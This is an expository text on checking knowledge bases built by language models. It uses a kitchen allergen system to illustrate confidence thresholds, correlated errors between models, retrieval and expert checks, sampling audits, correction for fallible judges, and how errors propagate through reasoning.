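Confidence is usually applied by setting a threshold and discarding every statement that scores below it. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 true facts about the allergens in a menu. A model makes 1,000 statements about them, of which 750 are true, and its confidence scores separate the true statements from the false ones fairly well.

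| Minimum confidence | Statements kept | True | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 750 | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 54% |
| 95% | 300 | 291 | 97% | 29% |

The highest threshold removes 241 false statements and 459 true ones. That loss might be acceptable in an encyclopedia, but the kitchen system treats any missing statement as false, so it would list as absent 459 allergens that the model had correctly named. The builder should use different thresholds for the two kinds of answer, keeping even a doubtful "contains" as a warning but requiring very high confidence for "does not contain".

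Discarding GPT-3's low-probability answers made it look useful for filling gaps in Wikidata. In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) first kept every answer and found an average accuracy of 53 percent for GPT-3, 49 percent for GPT-4 and 28 percent for ChatGPT. They then sorted GPT-3's answers about known facts by the probability of the first token and chose a cut-off for each relation. Above the cut-offs, GPT-3 could fill 27 million of 47 million gaps. Human checkers searched the web for evidence on 800 of the new statements and rated them. From these ratings, the researchers estimated an overall accuracy of 90 percent, counting "likely" as correct. They put the total cost at $168,000, or less than a cent per new fact.

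About 96 percent of those 27 million facts concern the language of a work or the languages a person speaks. A title or name often indicates the language. For other relations, the checkers found far lower accuracy among the new statements, with 30 percent for countries of origin, 24 percent for owners and 14 percent for capitals. The cut-offs came from tests on known facts, where accuracy was at least 75 percent, so a cut-off that works on facts already in a knowledge base can fail on the missing ones. One possible reason is that a region with no capital listed in Wikidata may not have one, which would make any answer wrong.

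More recent evidence shows that a threshold doesn't necessarily work better with a stronger model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used data from 53 members of a graduate course, who had asked models from the GPT-4.1 family difficult questions, repeating each question 50 times. The confidence score was the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one. The results below are for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at a threshold of 80 percent.

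| Model | Wrong without threshold | Kept | Wrong among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers, but discarding those below the agreement threshold barely reduced its error rate. The threshold helped much more when the mini model reasoned first. In a smaller test on Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7's answers also passed the threshold more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but 36 percent of Opus's high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20 percent of Sonnet's.

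These questions are much harder than "does marzipan contain almond?", and a few may have wrong answers in the key. Some of the consistency also came from a bias against option D, which the models chose too rarely whatever it contained. When Ding shuffled the options, the mini model's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent, though both figures are rough because there were only 48 questions. A bias against an option letter can't arise in a crawl, because open questions have no option letters. Because of these differences, the error rates don't carry over to ingredients, but a builder can't assume that an answer is right because a leading model gives it 50 times out of 50.

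### "Many models agree, so it is probably true"

Asking several models can expose errors that one model makes habitually, but only if the others don't share them. The argument for doing so goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved in 1785 that a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and that voters err independently. Suppose three models each answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2 percent of the time and all three are wrong 0.8 percent of the time, so a unanimous answer is true in 98.5 percent of cases. If the models always make the same mistakes, a unanimous answer is true in only 80 percent of cases, the same as a single model's answer.

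The condition about individual accuracy often holds for familiar subjects. Independence is much harder to defend, since developers train their models on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

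Random choice is too low a standard for judging shared errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They also measured the similarity of the two models' writing by how much space a compression program saved when it compressed their texts together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 for shared errors, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models therefore helps, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

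Ding found the same problem across providers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as expected from each model's usual wrong choices. Both were typically confident in these answers. With Claude Opus 4.7 in place of Sonnet, the two models chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both missed, which could be chance.

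A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models without internet access 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

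The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models, which had an average accuracy of about 75 percent. Voting is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best. But it produced less than half of the gain that Condorcet's theorem predicts for models with independent errors. With that average accuracy, 15 such models would have produced a correct majority more than 98 percent of the time.

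Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and infer that the models collectively "know" the answers. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

### The effective number of sources

A short calculation shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra sources. Suppose K sources each give an estimate whose error has variance v, and the errors of any two sources have correlation r. The variance of their average adds up K individual variances and the covariances of K(K − 1) ordered pairs, each equal to r × v, and divides the total by K²:

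variance of the average = [K × v + K(K − 1) × r × v] ÷ K² = v × [1 + (K − 1)r] ÷ K

The average of n independent sources has variance v ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be as informative as the K correlated ones:

n = K ÷ [1 + (K − 1)r]

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for votes, where each source is simply right or wrong. With r = 0, twenty sources count as twenty, and with r = 1 they count as one. For K = 20 and r = 0.95, the result is

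n = 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.95) = 20 ÷ 19.05 ≈ 1.05

Adding more sources barely helps, because the effective number, n, can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 1.053 here. The errors in Zou and Liu's audit were about this strongly correlated, so averaging 20 answers didn't improve the estimates of effect sizes. Repeating a judgement with one model also adds little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123 for the model with the most correlated ratings.

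Agreement between different models is a better check than agreement between repeated answers from one model, though not by as much as the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better.

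| Sources | Number | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

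The three leading models were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made many of their errors together. Using models from three different companies did not prevent this, since leading models from different companies shared, on average, about as many errors as models from Google alone. Leading and small models shared few errors with each other, which is why the mixed group has the highest effective number. But independence is only valuable when the sources are also accurate, and the mixed group's majority vote was right less often than that of the three leading models (91.5 percent compared with 93.3 percent).

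The formula needs the correlation between the models' errors, and measuring that requires knowing the correct answers for at least a sample. Using the correlation between their answers instead exaggerates the models' dependence, because accurate models also agree when they are right. Two models that never made a mistake would count as one source. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) uses this method for five models, with a correlation of about 0.52, which makes them equivalent to 1.6 independent sources.

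Correlation can also differ greatly between subjects, which an average doesn't show. The same models might err almost independently on well-known dishes but all repeat the same mistake from one web page about a regional dish. The effective number describes how much an average varies, and Hossain and colleagues warn against using it to predict how often a majority will be right.

### Disagreement as a cheap warning

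Agreement among models is some evidence that an answer is right, even when the models are correlated. In Kohli's study, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9 percent of those answers matched the human majority. On the other 681 items, the models' vote was right only about 63 percent of the time. In the Colombian results, at least 95 percent of the unanimous answers were right, compared with just under 80 percent of the majority answers on the other questions.

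Occasionally the models are right and the reference is wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined a test of more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. So when models almost unanimously contradict a reference work, there is good reason to check the reference. Such cases are exceptional, however, and the key was usually right.

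Disagreement is more reliable evidence, because two different answers to a question with a single correct answer can't both be right. It also shows where checking is most useful. Someone who checked only the items on which Kohli's nine models disagreed would have examined 68 percent of the material and found 90 percent of the vote's errors. That saves only a third of the work, but Kohli had deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Models should disagree less often on plainer facts, leaving fewer answers to check.

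A second model closely related to the first will repeat too many of its errors, while a much weaker one will raise many false alarms through its own mistakes. A model of similar ability that shares fewer errors would be ideal, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such pairs are becoming harder to find as models improve.

Suppose two models answer all 7,000 of the kitchen's questions about ingredients and allergens, and disagree on 250. Exactly one model is wrong in each of those cases, so a cook who reads the 250 labels will correct 250 wrong answers. The models agree on the other 6,750 questions, but they may both be wrong. For example, both may confidently say that Worcestershire sauce contains no fish.

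## Checks against outside evidence

Written sources, specialists and measurements can expose errors that all models share. For example, the label on a bottle of Worcestershire sauce lists anchovies, which contradicts the claim that the sauce contains no fish, even if that claim appears in every model's answer. Consulting outside evidence takes more effort than writing another prompt, and the evidence can be wrong too.

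### Searching for evidence

Retrieval checking compares a statement with documents found by a search. It has three steps.

1. Split the text into single claims. "Worcestershire sauce contains anchovies and suits vegans" makes two claims, of which only one is true. A triple is already a single claim, but a program usually has to put it into words before searching for it.
2. Search for evidence. The system in *AgentKGV* (2026) rewrites its query and searches again if the first documents don't settle the matter. The one in *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) has the model work out what evidence is still missing before each search.
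3. Judge the evidence. A language model reads the documents and decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. *GraphMERT* (2025) also requires the judge to check that the triple is well formed. Otherwise a passage about almonds in marzipan might seem to support (almond, contains, marzipan).

Searching for outside evidence on each claim catches false statements, such as that tahini contains peanuts, if people have described the subject correctly in writing. It misses omissions, because there is no claim to search for, and it can confirm a common mistake. It takes at least one search and one model call per claim, which is manageable for a menu but adds up over millions of triples.

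Failing to find outside evidence for a claim does little to show that the claim is false. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026) searched Wikipedia for sentences matching the triples of a standard test set and found no match for many of them, but it warns that the evidence may exist where it didn't look. Its own method has a model write the missing sentence, which the paper says is not independent evidence. Obscure subjects are harder to check because many have no usable pages at all, as Saeed and Razniewski found with model-written encyclopedias. Checking against another knowledge base has a similar limit. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) tests a fact by looking for a second chain of facts that connects the same two entities, but few facts have one.

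The accuracy figures for these checkers mostly come from comparing averages. The automatic and manual checks by Hu and colleagues came within 2 percentage points of each other for both GPTKB 1.5 and GPTKB 2.0. The manual sample for GPTKB 1.5 had only 100 triples, which gives a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so such a close match is partly luck.

Two judges can also agree on the share of true statements while disagreeing about which ones are true. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check whether recommended products and films were in a catalogue. The model made 24 mistakes in what works out to 200 cases, but 8 were in one direction and 16 in the other, so they changed the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. It misjudged a quarter of the Amazon products. Such a checker may be accurate enough to estimate an error rate, but using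 it to delete entries will remove some true ones and keep some false ones.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model is more likely to adopt a source's mistake if it already found that wrong answer plausible. If the model that left out the anchovies also judges the evidence, it is therefore more likely to accept a web page that wrongly calls the sauce vegetarian.

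### Sources that copy one another

Three web pages that make the same claim may all have taken it from a fourth. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9 percent had a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28 percent of the collection and so lacked many of the matching articles.

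They then tested whether language models count copies as separate evidence. Four models judged 80 false claims about invented people, with invented news reports as the only evidence. The table shows the share of claims each model accepted as true.

| Judge | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one wire story | Three differently worded reports |
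|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models treated reprints as confirmation and mostly ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note, but it still accepted 36 percent of the claims when the three reports differed in wording and a note called them rewrites of one story. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, as expected, since they had no other evidence. Newer models may handle copies better, but a builder can't assume that.

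Removing the copies before the judge sees them is safer. Metales and colleagues compared articles by their overlapping five-word sequences. This method caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded. Another test is to check whether nearly all the people, places and organisations named in a report also appear in an earlier, similar one. If they do, the later report is probably a rewrite.

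Both tests were run on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims. Showing phi4 only one report from each group of copies reduced the share of false claims it accepted from around 60 percent to 9 percent for copies and 14 percent for rewrites, or 34 percent when the rewriter also invented new details. The filter also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama. The test for rewrites recognised only 17 percent of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source in their normal work, and neither test detects separate outlets that agree to publish the same lie.

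A person can more simply trace each source to the act that produced its evidence, such as an interview or a measurement, and count those acts. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives this rule to its judges. Three food blogs that copied one cookbook count as one piece of evidence, while a manufacturer's label and a laboratory test count as two. Medical reviewers do much the same when they link all the papers that report one clinical trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a language model can recognise that two papers come from the same trial and still give them too much credit as separate evidence.

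### What specialists correct

Specialists can judge statements that no document settles and add conditions that a model left out. In a software-tuning study published in November 2026, Srinivasan and Menzies compared this kind of review with two cheaper sources of help. Each method had 24 measurements to find good settings for a program. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method reached the best statistical rank, which several methods could share.

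| What guided the search | All 49 tasks | The 8 tasks with specialists |
|---|---|---|
| A model with a few measured examples | 36 | 6 |
| The same, plus retrieved documentation | 33 | 4 |
| The same, plus the model's own rules | 36 | 5 |
| The same, with each proposal checked against those rules | 44 | 5 |
| A model with rules corrected by specialists | not tested | 7 |
| A simple search without a language model | 34 | 7 |

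Documentation didn't help, and it did worst on programs with many settings, perhaps because manuals rarely explain how a dozen settings interact. Checking each proposal against the model's own rules cost only half a cent and took only three and a half minutes per run. But this check uses no outside evidence, so it catches proposals that break a rule without detecting whether the rule itself is false.

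The specialists reviewed the rules themselves. Of 61 claims, they accepted 47, changed 8, were unsure about 5 and rejected 1. The specialist who rejected a claim said it made no sense to keep one of a database's safeguards on to limit the damage from switching off another. A typical change added a condition. For example, one claim was that changing requirements raise a project's cost and leave teams idle, and a specialist replied that this doesn't apply to tiny changes.

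Another specialist accepted the same claim as it stood. The two had reviewed the same eight claims independently and, judging by the published totals, gave different verdicts on three or four. The disagreements did no harm here, because both sets of rules led to the same typical result, but the verdict on a claim evidently depends on which expert checks it. Each review took 6 to 10 emails over 5 to 17 days. Most replies were one to three lines, though nobody recorded the time spent on them.

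Experts can also find gaps in the reference. Bouchouras, Bitilis and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for the Engineering of a Parkinson Disease Monitoring and Alerting Ontology*, had people and language models take turns building an ontology. People set its scope and the questions it should answer, a model drafted it, and people compared the draft with an existing ontology of 41 classes and merged the two. The researchers scored the drafts against that same ontology. With Google's Gemini, the joint method produced 50 classes, of which 19 matched, giving 38 percent accuracy and 46 percent completeness.

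The researchers then reviewed the other 31 classes, acting as domain experts, and accepted all of them. Some, such as "Rigidity" and "Cognitive Impairment", were obvious omissions from the reference. The revised scores were 100 percent accuracy and 122 percent completeness. Completeness cannot exceed 100 percent, but the researchers had divided the 50 correct classes by the original 41 in the reference. If the 31 new classes belong in the ontology, the full list has at least 72 classes, and completeness is at most 69 percent.

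Across four models, the researchers also accepted 85 of the 97 unmatched classes from their own joint method but none of the 25 from simple prompting. Either simple prompting produced much worse unmatched classes or the researchers reviewed them differently. The models are long out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason to have reviewers judge entries without knowing which method produced them.

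Human labels can be wrong too. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), a model disagreed with carefully prepared expert labels in 16 cases. When the annotators reviewed these cases, they found oversights in their own work. However, they could see the model's detailed reasoning, which speeds up a review but may also sway the reviewers.

### Reviewers who accept plausible errors

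A reviewer who sees a suggested answer tends to accept it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error let more wrong suggestions through than those who did not. Bonus payments for good work made no consistent difference. A person's attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance, and sceptics caught more errors. Many review tools similarly make corrections laborious by requiring reviewers to fill in a form to reject a suggestion they could accept with one click.

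Expert review can miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a language model's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors (29 percent of the smallest and 55 percent of the largest) and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings.

Suppose a reviewer with those rates checks 1,000 kitchen entries, 50 of them false. The reviewer flags 22 of the false entries and 95 of the true ones. If the builder deletes everything flagged, accuracy rises only from 95 to 96.8 percent, and the knowledge base loses 95 true facts. Rating a lesson is a much vaguer task than reading an ingredient list, so the cook should do better than these rates, but the builder should measure the cook's accuracy to check.

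Bad advice can also lead people to change correct answers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 assessments of tissue samples by medical experts who had AI advice. In 38 of them, about 7 percent, wrong advice led the expert to abandon a correct first assessment. In another 29, correct advice led the expert to fix a wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

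The kitchen builder can avoid much of the problem by hiding the model's answer from the cook. The cook reads the label and ticks the allergens, and a script compares the ticks with the knowledge base. If reviewers have to see the entries, the builder can mix in known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Measurements

Observed data can correct written sources, models and specialists all at once. If every cookbook says that simmering removes the alcohol from a sauce, a laboratory can measure how much remains. Every method in the tuning study used measurements this way. After the model's first proposals, the search chose each new setting from the results so far, so it could recover from a bad rule. The simple search used only measurements, and it matched the specialists.

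Measurements are often the slowest check. Srinivasan and Menzies cite a study in which exploring 11 settings of a video encoder took 1,536 hours. Measurements also cover only what somebody thought to test, and they usually test several statements together. For example, if a guest reacts to the chips, the cause may be the fryer, the seasoning or a mistake in the recipe.

A few clean results prove little about rare problems. Suppose a laboratory finds no prawn protein in ten portions of chips from a shared fryer. If 26 percent of all portions carried traces, ten clean ones would still happen about 5 percent of the time. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the tests therefore rule out a contamination rate above about 26 percent, but they don't rule out a rate of 10 percent.

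### Filters trained on human labels

When there are too many statements for people to read, they can label a few thousand and train a classifier to predict their labels for the rest. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) did this with about 6.5 million commonsense statements written by GPT-3, such as "X starts running, so X gets in shape". Crowd workers labelled 10,000 as acceptable or not, and the researchers trained a small language model on most of those labels. They then discarded the statements it scored lowest and had people rate a sample of the remainder.

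| Collection | Statements | Acceptable to human raters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| GPT-3, mild filter | 5.1 million | 88.4% |
| GPT-3, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% |
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% |

The filter caught clumsy wording and contradictions, such as "X cannot find his shirt, so X is wearing a shirt". Generating the statements cost about $6,000, compared with an estimated $40,000 for the ones people wrote. Collecting 10,000 labels would add $1,700, at the 17 cents the researchers paid per rating.

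The strict filter also removed more than half of the acceptable statements, reducing them from about 5.1 million to 2.4 million. That loss is unacceptable in a kitchen system that treats missing facts as false.

This method suits commonsense knowledge because people can judge such statements without looking anything up, and the false ones often look odd. "Worcestershire sauce contains no fish" is usually false but looks normal. A labeller who doesn't check the ingredients may accept it, and a classifier trained on such labels will learn which statements sound right. Even if labellers do check, the classifier's verdicts on sauces they didn't cover will be guesses. The method works best on errors that share a visible pattern, such as a relation that the model always writes backwards.

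### Auditing a random sample

An audit checks a random sample in order to estimate the error rate of the whole collection. In a simple random sample, every entry has the same chance of selection. If a share p of n sampled entries is true, the 95 percent confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose a checker finds that 380 of 400 sampled triples are true. The estimated accuracy of the knowledge base is then 95 percent, with a margin of 2.1 points either way at 95 percent confidence. A sample of 400 gives about the same margin for a knowledge base of ten thousand triples as for one of a hundred million. The confidence level means that about 95 percent of the intervals from many such audits would contain the true accuracy.

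The formula breaks down if the sample has no errors, because the margin becomes zero. A direct calculation works better. If 1 percent of all entries were false, the chance of drawing 300 true ones in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If 1 percent of entries were false, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors just under 5 percent of the time. Finding no errors in such a sample therefore supports an error rate below about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. In general, a random sample of n entries with no errors supports a rate below about 3 ÷ n, so showing that fewer than one entry in a thousand is false takes about 3,000 error-free entries. If the checker finds even one error, this rule no longer applies and the limit is higher.

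Randomly chosen entries are tiring to check because each one concerns a different subject. A clustered sample draws groups of related entries, such as several facts about one ingredient. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) used clusters to audit 11,184 links between terms in medical abstracts and entries in standard vocabularies. Experts needed 24.6 seconds to check a link when its term differed from the previous one and 13.0 seconds when it was the same. Checking 2,749 links took about 13 hours and gave an estimated accuracy of 91.5 percent, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points.

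Martinelli and colleagues calculate that this took 29 percent less time than checking the same links in random order. That comparison holds the number of links constant, but an auditor needs to compare the time required for the same margin of error. By the formula above, a simple random sample needs only about 134 links for a margin of 4.7 points, and checking them would take less than an hour. Their margin is surprisingly wide even for a clustered sample, so the case may not be typical.

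Checking facts in clusters makes the estimate less precise, because errors about one subject tend to occur together. If the model has confused tahini with peanut butter, five facts about tahini may all be wrong for the same reason. The formula for correlated sources also applies here, so five facts whose errors have correlation r count as 5 ÷ (1 + 4r) independent ones. At the speeds Martinelli and colleagues measured, five facts about one subject take 3.1 times as long to check as a single fact. Clustering therefore saves time only if r is below about 0.15.

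An auditor can also divide the collection into groups, called strata, sample each one separately, and weight the results by group size. In the medical abstracts, accuracy was 97.9 percent for links about bacteria and the microbiome and 85.1 percent for links about chemicals and genes, a difference that a single overall figure would not show.

None of these designs can detect omissions if the auditor samples from the knowledge base's own entries. To estimate completeness, the auditor has to sample real products, for example by taking random bottles off the shelf and checking whether the knowledge base lists every allergen on each label.

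### Correcting for a fallible judge

A language model can judge thousands of entries for the price of a few hours of an expert's time, but its errors distort the result. If the builder knows how often the model errs, the builder can correct the result with simple algebra. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening.

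Suppose the judge accepts 95 percent of true entries and 20 percent of false ones, and 86 percent of all entries pass. If θ is the true accuracy, the entries that pass are 95 percent of the true ones plus 20 percent of the false ones:

0.86 = 0.95 × θ + 0.20 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (0.86 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.88

About 88 percent of the entries are true, or 880 out of 1,000. The judge passes 836 of these true entries and rejects 44. Of the 120 false entries, it passes 24 and rejects 96.

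*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the builder has to estimate the two acceptance rates from entries that people have labelled. A good knowledge base contains few false entries to label. If the 20 percent acceptance rate for false entries comes from a judge accepting two out of ten, the real rate could easily be 50 percent, and the corrected accuracy would then be 80 percent instead of 88. In the catalogue study, only three of the labelled films were missing from the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

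A weak judge makes this worse, because dividing by a smaller difference between the two acceptance rates magnifies sampling errors more. A margin of 3 points becomes 4 with rates of 95 and 20 percent, and 10 with rates of 80 and 50 percent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the corrected estimate can be further from the truth, on average, than the uncorrected one.

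*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) stresses that the labelled entries must also resemble the ones under test. A judge that accepts 20 percent of false statements about famous dishes may accept far more of those about regional ones. If a judge reports no errors, the builder can't tell without human labels whether the true error rate is zero or substantial. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found only about a fifth of the known types of error in a company's transaction system.

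### Sampling by risk, or checking everything

An audit estimates the average error rate, which can be low even when answers on one topic are often wrong. Suppose the kitchen system holds 7,000 answers, and the only errors are in 50 of the 100 answers about regional sauces. The overall error rate is 0.7 percent, yet anyone who asks about those sauces gets a wrong answer half the time. A random sample of 300 would contain about four answers on the subject, and it would miss all 50 errors more than one time in ten. Even if the audit found some of the errors, it would not show whether the answer about an unsampled sauce was right.

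Correcting for the judge's errors doesn't change this. In the example with 1,000 entries, the builder knows that about 24 of the 860 accepted entries are false, but not which ones.

When some errors do much more harm than others, the auditor should check the dangerous entries more heavily. In the kitchen, these are the "does not contain" answers for ingredients with many components, such as sauces and pastes. Martinelli and colleagues suggest giving priority to entries that appear in many relations, since one mistake there affects many conclusions. Entries on which two models disagree are also good candidates for extra checking.

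A sample chosen by risk needs weighting before it can give an overall figure. Suppose the cook checks all 500 high-risk answers and finds 450 right, then checks a random 300 of the other 6,500 and finds 297 right. Simply pooling the results gives 747 out of 800, or 93.4 percent. Weighting each group by its size gives

(500 × 0.90 + 6,500 × 0.99) ÷ 7,000 = 98.4 percent

The weighted figure applies to the collection before any corrections. The cook can correct the 50 errors in the high-risk group, which would leave an estimated 65 in the rest of the collection.

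Checking every answer makes sense when a single error can do serious harm and a reliable source is readily available. The kitchen's 7,000 answers cover 500 ingredients, and each ingredient's label covers all 14 allergens, so the cook can check them all by reading 500 labels. At two minutes per label, this takes about 17 hours. By contrast, checking a million general triples at 24.6 seconds each would take one person more than three years of full-time work.

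## Fitness for use: how errors travel through reasoning

A knowledge base is fit for a use if its errors rarely change the decisions people base on it, and do little harm when they do. The same knowledge base can be fit for one use and unfit for another. If the kitchen system's entry for Worcestershire sauce omits anchovies, the system can still plan a week's shopping, because the list needs only the name of the sauce, but it can't safely advise a guest with a fish allergy. An overall accuracy of 95 percent doesn't show which uses are safe, because that depends on how many entries a decision needs, which entries they are, and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

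### Ten facts at 95 percent

Suppose a conclusion needs two facts, each with a 95 percent chance of being true, and their errors are independent. Both are true with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Each further fact multiplies the result by 0.95 again, so for ten facts it is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

All ten premises are therefore true only about 60 percent of the time. Longer arguments need much more accurate facts.

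| Accuracy of each fact | All 3 true | All 10 true | All 100 true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 41% | 5% | almost never |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

The top row matches NELL, an automatically built knowledge base. According to *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025), about 26 percent of NELL's content, roughly 600,000 triples, is wrong. The last column matters for a system like Cyc, whose arguments often run to a hundred steps.

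If the errors aren't independent, the share of cases in which all ten facts are right can be anywhere from 50 percent, when every error occurs in a different case, to 95 percent, when the errors all occur in the same cases. A conclusion can also be true despite a false premise. A system that wrongly lists almond in a cake's icing is still right that the cake contains almond if there is marzipan underneath.

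Redundancy helps for the same reason. If two separate arguments support a conclusion, each with ten premises, at least one has only true premises 84 percent of the time. If they share five premises, the figure falls to 73 percent, because an error in a shared premise affects both arguments.

The kitchen system gets this benefit when it warns a guest but not when it declares a dish safe. One correct entry for marzipan is enough for an almond warning. To declare a dish with ten ingredients safe, the system relies on none of them having an almond entry. If each ingredient without an almond entry is 95 percent likely to be almond-free, and the errors are independent, all ten are almond-free only about 60 percent of the time.

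### Rules and sound proofs

A wrong rule usually does more harm than a wrong fact because more conclusions depend on it. Suppose the menu has 200 dishes, four of which contain tahini, and each dish is checked for 14 allergens. The false entry about peanuts in tahini can change the peanut advice for those four dishes. The false rule that a dish contains an allergen only if every ingredient does affects all 2,800 answers, one for each combination of dish and allergen.

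A random audit can easily miss such a rule. In a file of 7,000 facts and 20 rules, a sample of 300 lines has about a 4 percent chance of including any particular rule. The builder should therefore check every rule and sample only the facts.

A proof procedure is sound if it never derives a false conclusion from true premises. Soundness offers no protection when a premise is false. From "hummus contains tahini" and "tahini contains peanut", a sound procedure proves that hummus contains peanut. The printed proof helps readers find the error only if they know that tahini is made from sesame.

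### A planning model before and after correction

An early experiment followed a model's errors through correction and into planning. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (May 2023), Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues had GPT-4 write PDDL models for a one-armed household robot, a delivery company and a tyre change. GPT-4 wrote one action at a time and kept a list of the terms it introduced. It then went through all the actions again with the full list, because a term from one action can reveal a condition missing from another. Graduate students who knew PDDL marked everything that needed correcting.

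| Domain | Actions | Parameters, conditions and effects | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 22 | 271 | 53 |
| Deliveries | 6 | 54 | 2 |
| Tyre change | 13 | 108 | 4 |

The delivery and tyre domains come from planning competitions, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training. In the household domain, GPT-4 made about one error for every five items, though some were only redundant conditions. GPT-3.5 Turbo made at least 350 errors across the three domains.

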